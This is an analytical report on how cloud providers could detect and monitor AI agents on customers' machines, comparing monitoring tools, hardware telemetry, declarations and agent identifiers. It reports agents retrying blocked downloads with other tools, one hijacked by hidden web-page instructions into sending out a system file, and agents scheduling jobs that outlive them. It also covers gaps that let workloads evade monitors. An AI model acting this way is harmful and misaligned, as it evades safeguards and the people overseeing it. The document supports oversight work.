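A richer behavioural detector would need to find habits that agents have and scripts lack. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded Claude Code's tool calls in 144 runs on 111 programming tasks, using two models. The agent did most of its file reading in the first 30% of a run, and its use of shell commands peaked between 40% and 80% of the way through. In 85% of runs with one model and 97% with the other, it ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and in one case 56 times. When the researchers gave it the same task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and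 produced three different solutions.

Variation between runs is the most promising of these signs, because job A would respond to the same failures in the same way every time. However, a provider would need to see the same task more than once, and the shop's tests fail differently each night. Rerunning tests is weaker evidence, since job A also reruns a test that times out. Zheng and colleagues did not record build pipelines' commands for comparison. Agents also may not share a single pattern. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that coding agents' use of a machine's resources varies substantially with the framework, even on comparable tasks.

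An agent's reaction to failure may be more revealing. *When AI agents look like attackers*, from the security company Sophos, reports telemetry that the company collected from customers' Windows computers over seven days in June 2026. In one example, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official website with a Windows utility that attackers often misuse. Sophos's software blocked the attempt. Codex tried several variations, then switched to a second such utility, which the software also blocked.

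Sophos observes that switching to another tool when the first one fails separates a live attacker from a simple script. On a server where nobody is logged in, such a switch would point towards an agent. But many ordinary installation scripts also try a second download tool when the first fails, so an observer would need to see a change of plan that no programmer had scripted in advance.

Agents set off several other rules that Sophos had written for attackers. Among the rules that blocked an action, counted by machines affected, 56.2% of the hits concerned stored passwords and similar secrets, and 28.8% concerned how a program was run. In one case, an add-on for controlling a browser decrypted data the browser had stored, which Sophos considers almost certainly benign. The percentages don't show how many agents ran without triggering any rule, and Sophos describes the data as a first, short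 sample. A provider that used such rules to find agents would also catch attackers, and would miss every agent that triggered none of them.

In one of the records, the command that started Claude Code included the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, so the agent did not ask anyone to approve its individual actions. A person may still have been watching, but the option is better evidence about supervision than a provider could get from logins or network traffic.

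A detector can also separate agents from scripts for the wrong reason. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) expected web-browsing agents to pause while the model worked and then act in a burst. They trained classifiers on 1,025 sessions in which Claude drove a browser, along with recordings of people and simulated bots. The classifiers identified every agent session, even when the researchers replaced the agent's cursor movements with a person's.

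The signal came from Playwright, the software that passed Claude's actions to the browser. Playwright doesn't produce the raw stream of pointer movements that a physical mouse does. A fixed script that used Playwright would presumably lack those movements too. Choudhary and colleagues could not check this because they generated their bots from statistical distributions instead of recording real ones.

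### Linking a model's reply to the next command

The most direct way to recognise an agent loop is to follow it from the model's reply to the command and back. Researchers have built tools that do much of this with eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks that each program is safe, then runs it whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a process starting.

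*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF programs to monitor agents. Some attach to the encryption library and copy each message just before the library encrypts it or just after it decrypts it. Others record new processes, opened files and network connections. To link a model's reply to an action, AgentSight checks whether the acting process descends from the agent, whether the action came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply, and whether a filename, web address or command in the reply reappears in the action. A second language model reads the combined record and reports anything suspicious.

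In job C, the reply might contain a command to run the checkout tests, and a shell would start that command a fraction of a second later. In job B, the reply is a summary, so no command would match it. Job F is harder to classify because the script writes the model's patch to a file, so the reply does match later activity. An observer would have to check whether the reply also determined what the script did next. AgentSight's published tests did not include fixed scripts that call a model.

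Zheng and colleagues found that AgentSight slowed Claude Code by an average of 2.9% on three programming tasks. In a separate case study, the agent followed hidden instructions in a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and a second model detected the attack. But AgentSight follows a chosen process and its descendants, so somebody has to identify the agent first.

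*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the messages instead. The tool searches decrypted text for markers of OpenAI's and Anthropic's message formats and gives each new exchange with a model a numbered label. In principle, this could reveal a model call by a program that nobody had identified as an agent. It would also reveal job B's single call, so someone would still have to examine what followed.

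### Jobs that outlive the agent

Suppose job C finds that a test database fills up every week. The agent writes a clean-up script, adds a line to the machine's cron table to run it every Sunday at four, and finishes. On Sunday, the scheduler starts the script. No model takes part, and the new process descends from the scheduler, not from the agent, so to an observer it is an ordinary cron job.

In one case reported by Sophos, the coding agent Cursor tried to put a script in the Windows startup folder, whose contents run each time the user logs in. Sophos's software blocked the attempt, and the company could not confirm what the script was for.

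AgentSight would lose track of the Sunday job because it runs outside the agent's process tree and starts days after the reply. AgentLoupe can follow the job because its labels pass from a process to any process it starts or file it writes, and from that file to any process that later opens or runs it. Bao and colleagues tested this with an agent that installed an hourly cron job, which later connected to an attacker's address. AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the exchange with the model that had produced the script. AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 4.5%, 7.7% and 8.0%.

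Labels can spread too far. If a labelled process writes to a shared file, every program that reads the file may be linked to the agent. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label with each independent prompt, but Bao and colleagues have not measured how often it makes a false link or misses a true one.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks processes and files without reading any messages. In all 120 runs of a controlled test, the tool followed a file written by an agent's script to an unrelated program that read it later. However, the tool keeps its file labels in memory, so they disappear when the machine restarts and may disappear when memory runs short. For example, a restart on Saturday would break the link to the Sunday job.

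| | AgentSight | AgentLoupe | Agent-Warden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | a chosen agent | a message in a known model format | a chosen agent |
| Reads messages to and from the model | yes | yes | no |
| Follows a file to an unrelated later program | no | yes | yes, until the label is lost |
| Measured slowdown | 0.4% to 4.9% | 4.5% to 8.0% | 0.2% to 3.5% |

The Sunday clean-up is best described as an effect of an agent's action, whether or not anyone can trace it. Adding the line to the cron table was the action, because a model's output selected it while the loop was running. An ordinary program then carries out the clean-up. If the script itself called a model in a loop, it would be a new agent started by a timer.

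A law could instead treat every program an agent wrote as part of the agent, but the category would soon cover much of the cloud. Canale and Soulis cite an estimate that 22.2% to 28.7% of 128,018 projects on GitHub already use coding agents. The law would also have to specify when a program stops counting as part of the agent, for example after a programmer has rewritten it.

The narrower answer leaves a practical gap, because stopping the agent loop does not stop the Sunday job. If a regulator ordered a provider to halt an agent, somebody would also have to find whatever the agent had scheduled. Job D's safeguard wouldn't help, since the programmer approves pushes to the repository and a change to the cron table isn't a push. Requiring approval for new scheduled jobs, or at least a record of them, would address the problem while the agent was still running.

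Canale and Soulis use a simple model to show how such leftovers might accumulate. Let X be the number of unapproved scripts, tools and automations in an organisation. Each month, A users of unapproved agents create ρ new items each, and the organisation removes a share δ of the items it already has. A fraction φ of the items are agents, each of which creates σ more items a month. The next month's total is then (1 − δ + σφ)X + ρA.

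The stock eventually levels off if σφ is less than δ and grows exponentially if it is greater. The Sunday clean-up adds one item but creates no others. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ and do not claim that any organisation has crossed the threshold.

### Access to the guest and its price

All these methods depend on evidence from inside the guest. The eBPF tools run in the kernel of the machine they observe, and on a rented virtual machine that kernel belongs to the customer. The provider could load such tools itself where it also runs the operating system, as with many managed containers.

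A provider can also read a virtual machine's memory from outside, because the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, normally has complete access to it. Google Cloud uses this access in a security service that looks for malicious software, such as programs that mine cryptocurrency without the owner's knowledge. The service scans a machine's memory when the customer creates the machine and every 30 minutes after that, without installing anything in the machine or pausing it. Among other things, it collects application names and each process's processor use. The service is on by default for customers of one premium product, but they can turn it off.

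A similar scan could look for known agent products, but a home-made agent would appear as Python or Node.js. Scans could also miss an agent that starts and finishes between them, since the coding tasks that Zheng, Yang and colleagues recorded took a median of about eight minutes.

Amazon has ruled out this kind of access. AWS says that Nitro, the system that runs its virtual machines, gives no system or person any way to read their memory. In a conference presentation, AWS (2026) says that its service terms also contain the restrictions on its operators. If a law required providers to scan guest memory, Google would therefore have to extend an existing service, while Amazon would have to redesign its machines and change its contracts.

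Customers can still let a provider inspect the inside of their machines. According to *AWS lâche les IA Mythos et GPT-6 Cyber sur les agents fantômes* (Boero, 2026), AWS announced on 1 December 2026 that it was extending Continuum, its automated security service, to AI agents that run unseen inside companies. Customers who want to find their own forgotten agents have a reason to cooperate, unlike customers with something to hide.

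The privacy risk depends on what the tool reads. Agent Detector never reads prompts or the contents of files, but its hourly findings together show when each person works with an agent. AgentSight and AgentLoupe read an agent's messages, which may contain source code, passwords and customers' records, and both pass their findings to a second model for analysis. To find the messages meant for a model, AgentLoupe also has to search the text that passes through the encryption library, which on the shop's server could include shoppers' orders. Agent-Warden reads no messages, but someone has to identify the agent for it first.

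European law limits this kind of monitoring by employers. Canale and Soulis explain that an employer can usually rely on its legitimate interest in securing its systems, but must collect only what it needs and inform its employees. An hourly scan of every laptop probably also requires a formal privacy impact assessment. In France, companies with at least 50 employees must first consult the works council.

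A hosting provider is in a weaker position because it does not employ the people whose data it stores, such as the customer's staff and shoppers. It normally handles that data on the customer's instructions, so it would probably need the customer's agreement or a specific legal obligation before searching for agents.

### Confidential virtual machines

Confidential computing prevents a cloud provider from reading the memory of a customer's virtual machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes one version, which AMD builds into its server processors. A separate secure processor on the chip creates an encryption key for each virtual machine and never gives it to the hypervisor. The chip uses that key to encrypt the virtual machine's memory, and it also encrypts the contents of the processor's registers whenever control returns to the hypervisor. The provider's staff and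 monitoring software can read only encrypted data, if anything. Google's memory scanner, for instance, does not work on Google's Confidential VMs.

Developers have begun to run agents in confidential machines because agents often handle secrets. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of the field, judges AMD's confidential machines well suited to agents that run in isolation. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, a system that runs agents inside these machines and matched the performance of ordinary ones in the paper's tests. Omega keeps a tamper-evident log of each agent's behaviour, but a provider could read it only if someone with access to the guest handed it over.

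A confidential machine's secure processor measures the initial contents of the guest's memory and signs the result, so an outsider can verify which software the machine started with. Asad and colleagues stress that this identifies the software but does not establish how it behaves. If job C's machine started from an approved image that included a monitoring tool, the signed measurement could show that the tool was there at the start, but not what the agent did that night.

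The provider still carries the machine's network traffic, so it can see a connection to a model API as well as before. It also controls when the guest runs, supplies its memory and storage, and can switch it off. Each time the guest returns control to the hypervisor, the hypervisor can record the exact time and the general reason, but not what the guest was computing.

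## Processor, memory and power measurements

A provider can measure a machine's processor, memory and power use even if it can't read the contents of the memory. Researchers have used such measurements to recognise one kind of customer activity, the training of AI models, with few errors.

### Classifying workloads to find AI training

The idea of sorting customers' workloads by hardware use comes from proposals to regulate very large models. In 2024, Heim and colleagues suggested that providers start with billing data, which show who has rented tens of thousands of AI chips joined by a fast network, and for how long. That sets an upper limit on the computation each customer could have done, so the provider can ignore all but a few customers.

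For the few remaining customers, the provider would use hardware measurements. Heim and colleagues expected large-scale training to keep its chips almost constantly busy, produce regular patterns of traffic between them and exchange little data with the internet. The provider could set thresholds for these signs by hand or train a classifier on labelled examples. It would also ask customers what they were running, compare their answers with the classifier's output and investigate doubtful cases.

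Earlier classifiers distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. But researchers mostly ran the labelled workloads themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues also warned that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested the idea on more varied hardware in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They used nine models of Nvidia graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models), from a laptop's to the largest in data centres. They read nine counters built into each chip once a second: power draw, temperature, memory in use, how busy the processor and memory are, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the rest of the machine. Of the 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference (using a finished model to produce output)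 and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

One classifier was 98.2% accurate at recognising training workloads. It detected 98.9% of them and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other workloads. It also worked on GPU models that were absent from the data it learned from. Its accuracy falls when someone disguises training specifically to defeat it.

The counters contain none of the customer's code, data or model, and reading them doesn't slow the customer's work. The method is therefore far less intrusive than the tools that read an agent's messages inside the guest.

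### Why training is recognisable

When a model answers a prompt, the chip does a calculation called a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) should change. The backward pass needs about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it. A customer can spread the extra work over time but can't skip it, because without it the model wouldn't learn.

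Training also includes a step that changes the parameters, during which the chip's power draw briefly dips. The chip probably spends most of this step moving data to and from memory. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, detected the step with a probe around the power supply cables of a single GPU, sampled ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on AI models it had not been trained on.

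Both of these classifiers learned from examples of model training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead fitted a detector only to the work a GPU's operator had declared, which was answering prompts and idling. The detector flagged anything that looked different. In a day of recordings, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used one GPU and a small model.

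This approach would not require a sample of every agent in existence, but it tolerates little variation in the workload it monitors. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference recordings, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU was idle. The shop could declare job A, its fixed-rule repair script, and the provider could record a few nights of it and flag any night that departed from the pattern. But job A's pattern changes with the tests that fail, and the shop's programmers change the code every day, so the provider could flag ordinary nights too.

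### What changes when the workload is an agent

All three studies measured GPUs, but job C's machine doesn't need a GPU if the agent calls a remote model. In that case, the shop's provider can measure only the agent's loop and tools.

If the shop rents a GPU and runs the model on it, the provider can measure the model's work. That work is inference, as it would be for a chatbot or for jobs B and F with a local model. Neither Rahman and Tajdari's classifier nor Gargiulo and Kulp's has a category for agents. A classifier that labelled the GPU work as inference would be right for both job C and job B, so the label would not distinguish them.

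Agents use a model somewhat differently from programs that send it single prompts. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found that a server that keeps its work from an agent's previous turn in memory can reuse it for most of the next prompt. The GPU then mostly generates new text, but the stored work has to stay in memory for a long time. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agent requests with ordinary ones on a commercial platform and calculated that 25 gigabytes of GPU memory could hold more than 176 ordinary requests at once but only 40 from agents.

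These are differences of degree, since a long chatbot conversation also reuses its history and a program that answers questions about long contracts also fills the memory. Neither study tested whether an observer could use these differences to identify agents.

### Processor use has no equivalent of the backward pass

An agent loop assembles text, sends it to a model and starts other programs. These steps use the same types of computation as scripts. The best evidence comes from *SPEC CPU2026* (Li, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a study of a new set of standard programs for comparing processors. On nine processors, the study measured 19 properties of each program, such as how many instructions the processor completed per clock cycle and how often it had to wait for data. It took the same measurements for four agent workloads, two in coding and two in web research, excluding the model itself.

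When the researchers grouped the programs by similarity, the agents clustered with the Python interpreter, two network simulators and a simulator of computer hardware. The distance from the agents to the nearest ordinary program was within the range of distances between ordinary programs. This is unsurprising, since the agents' work consisted largely of running Python code and handling web requests. The study compared benchmark programs rather than customers' cloud jobs, so live workloads could still differ. But a provider is unlikely to find a consistent processor behaviour that identifies agents as reliably as the backward pass identifies training.

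### Idle time and sudden bursts

The timing of the work may be more useful. According to *TenonAgent* (2026), an agent's machine does almost nothing while it waits for a remote model, and a tool call can then cause a sharp burst of processor, disk and memory use.

Several groups have measured this pattern, mostly to help providers waste less capacity. Zheng and colleagues recorded Claude Code's tool calls on programming tasks and sampled its processor and memory use every second. Memory stayed near 185 megabytes between tool calls and rose for a second or two during them. In the most extreme run, memory peaked at about four gigabytes, 15.4 times the average. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of agent on a rented virtual machine. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports on the sandboxes in which the Chinese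 AI company DeepSeek trains and evaluates agents.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Processor use | Ordinary jobs measured alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 144 runs of a coding agent | average of 13.2% of one core with one model, 7.6% with another | none, but older published figures |
| Choi and colleagues | the tools of three kinds of agent | average of 86% for document retrieval, 22% for coding, 14% for web search | none |
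| Park and colleagues | two open-source agents in controlled tests | idle more than 80% of the time | none |
| Huang and colleagues | DeepSeek's sandboxes over one week | about 90% of sandboxes averaged no more than 5% of the capacity requested | none |

Park and colleagues also examined about 100 agent sandboxes on the commercial platform and found similar spikes. Low average use is therefore common among agents, but not universal. The retrieval agents in the table searched a large local collection of documents and kept the processor busy for most of each task. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) describes a chemistry agent whose molecular modelling tool took at least 85% of the running time for heavy molecules. On a provider's graphs, that agent would probably look like a scientific batch job.

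Low average use doesn't point to an agent either. The shop's price-checking bot spends most of its time waiting for other companies' websites to respond, and a small web server may handle few requests overnight. DeepSeek's sandboxes typically lasted 15 to 17 minutes, which is also an ordinary length for a build.

Zheng and colleagues come closest to comparing the coding agent with ordinary cloud workloads. In the older studies they cite, batch jobs used 80% to 100% of the processor and their memory use hardly rose above its average, while continuously running services used 10% to 40% of the processor. The coding agent, with its low average and sudden peaks in memory, looks different from both. But the figures for batch jobs and services come from other machines and earlier years, and they don't include build pipelines.

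The comparison with build pipelines matters most for telling job C from job A. Running tests took 73.3% of the coding agent's shell time with one model and 44.5% with the other, and installing packages took about another 10%. A build pipeline spends its time on the same two activities, so the bursts could look identical. None of the studies in the table ran agents beside a build pipeline or a batch job, and a search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no other study that did. Nobody yet knows how often a detector based on these measurements would mistake one for the other.

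If the bursts are the same, a provider would have to rely on the gaps between them. But Job F, the fixed sequence of model calls, also has gaps while it waits for a model, and a pipeline has gaps while it downloads packages or waits for another server.

Some gaps in processor activity occur because the agent is waiting for a person. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) draws on a day of records from three applications in commercial use, including 35,037 sessions with a coding agent. Sessions spent far more time idle than working, partly because users needed time to think or to approve an action. An idle processor looks the same whether the agent is waiting for a model or for the programmer who approves job D's pushes, so the measurements don't help establish whether an agent is unattended.

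The idle gaps also depend on what providers charge. Park and colleagues calculated from AWS's prices that suspending a sandbox after every tool call would cut the charge for running it by 65%, but the charges for saving and restoring its state would bring the total to 4.9 times the cost of leaving it on. Customers therefore have good reason to leave agents' machines idle. If suspension became cheap, much of the idle time would disappear from the provider's measurements, and a detector trained on today's pattern would need new examples.

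### Covert cryptocurrency mining

Providers already look for unwanted cryptocurrency mining programs, which use resources in a recognisable way. A mining program repeats the same calculation as fast as the hardware allows, usually for as long as it can. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2019 study in which Gangwal and colleagues used processors' built-in event counters to find covert mining. Gangwal's team predicted that miners might be able to hide by slowing down, but would lose some profit.

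Google's memory scanner records processor use as part of the evidence it gathers when looking for cryptocurrency miners.

Mining is also easier for a provider to act on. When an intruder mines on a customer's machine, the customer gets the bill, so they will usually welcome a warning. The shop installed job C on purpose and would gain nothing from a warning that it was running. If job C started mining one night, the provider might well notice and suspend the machine, but it could not tell from the measurements that an agent had started the mining.

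## Labels, customer declarations and agent identifiers

The shop's programmers know that job C is an agent and that job A isn't, because they wrote both. A provider could ask them instead of inferring this from packets and processor load. How far the provider can rely on the answer depends on who vouches for it, what is checked and the consequences of a false answer. The table lists five ways of labelling a workload as an agent, from weakest to strongest.

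| Form of label | Who vouches for it | What someone checks | What a false label costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag on a machine or job | the customer | nothing | usually nothing |
| Declaration at sign-up or deployment | the customer | often nothing, though the provider can compare it with other evidence | whatever the contract sets, such as suspension |
| Purchase of a managed agent product | the provider, from its own sales records | that the customer bought and started the product | a bill for something the customer didn't need |
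| Signed credential | whoever issues it | that the sender holds the right key, plus whatever the issuer chose to check first | loss of the credential |
| Hardware attestation | the maker of the chip | which software the machine started with | faking one means defeating the chip's protections |

### Tags and declarations

A tag is a short label, such as `purpose=agent`, that customers attach to a rented machine to sort their bills or find the machine later. The shop could tag job C's machine in a few seconds, but it could just as easily forget to move the tag when it moved the job. The provider can't infer anything from a missing tag, since most customers with no agents would never think to add one.

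A declaration fills that gap by requiring an answer. If the provider asks every customer at deployment whether the workload includes an AI agent, it can later hold a false "no" against the customer. It can also ask about supervision. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists claims that someone might make about an agent, including the tools it can use, how it handles sensitive data and "the level of autonomy with which the agent is authorized to act". The shop could declare that job C acts without approval and that job D needs approval for each push. But the provider would learn only how the shop meant to run each job, and a programmer can change how a job runs partway through a session.

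Honest customers will also get the answer wrong. In *What is an AI Agent?*, the technology writer Hood guesses that more than half of the products sold as AI agents, and maybe 75%, are scripted automation that includes a model call. This is one person's impression, and Hood promotes his own protocol for what he considers real agents. Still, if a vendor had sold the shop job F, the fixed sequence of model calls, as an agent, the shop would declare it as one in good faith. A provider would get better answers by asking whether a model's output repeatedly determines what the program does next.

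### Products that settle the question at the sale

A provider that sells agents as a product doesn't need to ask customers which workloads are agents. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a security service that Google built on this basis, which looks for attacks on agents that customers deploy to its Agent Runtime. A watcher process, which can take up to a minute to start, collects events while the agent runs. Google's software then searches these events for signs of an attack, such as known malicious programs, attempts to break out of the container, or a shell started by a process that doesn't normally start one. Other detectors read logs and report, for example, an agent that scans a network for open ports.

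None of these detectors has to determine whether a workload is an agent, because the customer already identified it as one by deploying it to Agent Runtime. If the shop ran job C on a plain virtual machine, the service would not cover it. The service also stores nothing unless it finds an incident, so it provides little record of what agents do.

Cloudways, a hosting business owned by DigitalOcean, rents out ready-made installations of the open-source agents OpenClaw and Hermes. It too knows which customers have agents, but it promises to do very little with that knowledge. Under the terms that Cloudways (2026) published in October, customers bring their own key for a model API, and the data passing between agent and model is outside Cloudways' "visibility and control". Cloudways also supplies templates, files of instructions that shape how an agent behaves. A template may describe limits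 on the agent, but the terms call these "guidance to the agent only", not technical controls. Cloudways does not enforce them, and the agent might not follow them.

Cloudways' terms require the customer to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", but don't commit Cloudways to checking that the customer does. Cloudways may suspend an instance immediately if it endangers the platform, and may disable features if it suspects misuse. A company writes terms like these to limit its liability, so they may understate what Cloudways could see if it looked. Even so, a provider can conclude from the sale of a managed agent only that an agent exists, not that it is unattended or that anyone has put limits on it.

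The label is also coarse. Hermes can run scheduled jobs that call no model, so if the shop ran job A on a Cloudways installation, the provider's records would still list an agent there. The larger gap is agents with no label, because a customer can build one with a few dozen lines of Python on an ordinary virtual machine, and it will not appear in any product's sales records.

### Agent identifiers

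An agent can present an identifier to any service it contacts, even one with no information about where the agent runs. Chan and colleagues' 2025 design has three parts. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company who can answer for it, as a number plate and a registry link a car to a driver. The link need not be public, since an intermediary could hold the name and release it only for a legal claim. Certification attaches claims about the agent, such as its authorised level of autonomy, and a way to check and revoke them. The agent ID is unique to one running instance, with its own user, history and tools, and can include the identity and certification information. If an agent splits a task among sub-agents, their IDs could link back to the original agent.

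Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in work led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, want operators of critical infrastructure to start requiring such IDs from outside agents. They reason that hospitals and banks are frequent targets, that some of these sectors will adopt agents early, and that regulators already have powers over many of them. They set three minimum requirements: a persistent identifier, structured information about the agent, and a registry that issues, updates and revokes IDs.

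They illustrate the idea with an invented hospital whose agent submits insurance claims. The hospital registers the agent and receives a signed token naming the hospital, the model, the permitted task and the employee who authorised it. The insurer's server checks the signature and confirms with the registry that the ID is active. When the agent starts asking for a patient's past records, which its token doesn't permit, the insurer blocks it and calls the hospital. The hospital then finds that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent.

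In this example the insurer gains most from the ID, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that IDs mainly benefit an agent's potential targets. The company that rents machines to the hospital would only carry an encrypted connection, so it wouldn't see the token. But a hosting provider is also a target when an agent calls its management interface to rent machines or change permissions, and it could ask for an ID there. This would cover an agent that manages cloud resources but not job C, which only edits and pushes code.

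Mittelsteadt and colleagues also argue that a missing ID is informative because it can direct attention to unaccounted-for traffic. But Chan and colleagues note that where a service deals with both agents and traditional software, extending an ID system to all the software could be infeasible, so a missing ID may only mean that the caller is an ordinary program. The insurer's claims service, for example, presumably receives requests from ordinary billing software every day. A missing ID is informative only if the service requires IDs from every program or gives agents a separate entry point.

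Chan and colleagues propose such entrances, which they call agent channels. A service could offer agents a simpler interface and higher request limits, and if something went wrong, it could shut the channel without affecting human users. Ordinary programs might use the channel too, but this would do little harm because its rules would also apply to them. A hosting provider could similarly offer a class of machine for agents, with better logging or cheaper suspension. The shop would then have a reason to label job C correctly, and if it put job A there by mistake, no one would need to correct it.

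### Signed requests

A name in a web request proves little, since any program can copy it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes Web Bot Auth as an emerging protocol for agents to prove their identity to websites. The agent's operator has a private key and publishes the matching public key. The agent's software signs each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. An impostor without the private key cannot produce a valid signature.

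The signature shows which operator sent the request. As Mittelsteadt and colleagues note, Cloudflare's implementation identifies the organisation, not each agent. The signature also doesn't establish that the sender is an agent, since the shop could sign its price-checking bot's requests in the same way. When an agent operates an ordinary browser session, it may have no straightforward way to present an identity, so its activity can look like a person's.

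### Agents as one more workload

The main internet-standards effort concerns how one program proves its identity to another. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, states in a heading that "Agents are workloads". It defines an agent as a workload that "iteratively interacts" with a language model and a set of tools, services and resources until it reaches a stopping condition.

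Job C meets this definition and job B doesn't, because B calls the model only once. Job F arguably meets it too, since it calls a model and runs tools repeatedly, and the draft allows the program's logic to determine when to stop. The diagram beside the definition is stricter, because it shows the model's output helping to select the next tool, which never happens in job F.

Under the draft, job C would receive exactly one identifier, a text address unique within the shop's systems. When the job starts, a provisioning service examines evidence about the program and its machine. If the evidence is good enough, the service issues a credential that ties a cryptographic key to the identifier. Job C presents this credential to the code repository when it pushes a fix. The credential soon expires, and the service replaces it automatically. The language model must never have access to the credential,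 so that nobody can trick the model into revealing it. Kasselman and colleagues call the usual alternative, a fixed API key, an "antipattern", partly because the key doesn't identify its user.

How much the credential proves depends on the evidence that the provisioning service accepted. Kasselman and colleagues list evidence ranging from hardware-backed measurements to "operator assertions", but require none of it. If the service relies only on the operator's assertion, the credential is a signed customer declaration. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that the underlying workload-identity standards don't address the scope of a task, so a valid credential could identify job C without showing what it may do that night.

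A more basic problem is that a provider can't pick out agents by the form of their identifiers, because Job A could have an identifier of the same form. The credential could include an extra attribute marking the workload as an agent, but such attributes are optional.

One advantage of this approach is that much of what it needs already exists. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of how Kasselman and colleagues' draft came about, sums up the draft's premise as "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the payments company Block already runs the underlying standards in production. In mid-August 2026 the draft was still a private proposal. Its public record shows that by 9 September the workload-identity group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, had adopted it and replaced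 it with a draft of its own. Adoption commits the group to working on the text but doesn't make it a standard.

### The case for a separate category

Hood thinks the standards writers are mistaken, because developers know a workload's tasks when they deploy it, while an agent discovers its tasks as it runs. He therefore thinks an agent should have a lasting identity that doesn't depend on any deployment, with an accountable owner and limits that other systems check on every request.

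The nightly jobs show a weakness in this distinction. Job C receives the same goal every night, so in one sense the shop knew its task at deployment and only the steps were unknown. Build pipelines would also fail Hood's test for a workload, since nobody knows at deployment what code they will run. The test works well only if "task" means a step selected by the program, and it is then nearly the same as testing whether a model chooses the next step.

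Others want to identify agents separately without building a separate identity system. Ni and Liu (2026), in *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, an earlier proposal from Huawei to the same IETF group, seek independent identities for agents within the workload framework. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) calls for organisations to treat agents as "distinct identities with their own lifecycle", but recommends extending existing identity systems. For a hosting provider, both approaches could lead to an ordinary workload credential with one additional field that marks the holder as an agent, and someone would still have to be responsible for what the field contains.

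The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not settled how AI agents should be identified. In a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, its cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with the task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware. The paper proposes a practical demonstration in enterprise settings, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *Shaping the future of AI security*. Such a project would do more to help a company track its own agents than to help a cloud provider recognise someone else's.

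The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In a post based on the comments, NIST described many of the problems as ones that have troubled identity management for decades, which favours treating agents as workloads. Companies that answered a separate NIST request for information tended to favour treating them differently. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare and others as wanting agents to have their own verifiable credentials, and reports a consensus that NIST's current identity guidelines are a foundation for agents but incomplete.

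The centre has published a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and is still collecting feedback to help decide whether a demonstration is the right response. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST now uses in place of "AI".) The page describes AI agents as one kind of software agent. Another month or two of comments is unlikely to produce a test that providers could use, and government has no working system to copy. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the official Doug Cossa said the US government does not yet have a unified way to establish agents' identities across its agencies.

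### Attestation of the software

Attestation through a confidential virtual machine's signed measurement makes the provider less dependent on the customer's word. If the measurement shows that the machine started with OpenClaw set to launch automatically, the provider has good evidence of an agent even if the customer did not declare one. But the customer has to share the measurement, and someone must already have matched it to OpenClaw.

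A machine that starts with only Linux and Python would produce the same measurement for job A and job C, because the shop could load either program afterwards. To support a declaration that no agent is present, the shop would need a sealed image that contains job A's script and can run nothing else. An auditor would have to read the script, and the shop would have to repeat the process whenever a programmer changed a line. This might be worthwhile for a payment system, but few customers would do it for a script that repairs tests.

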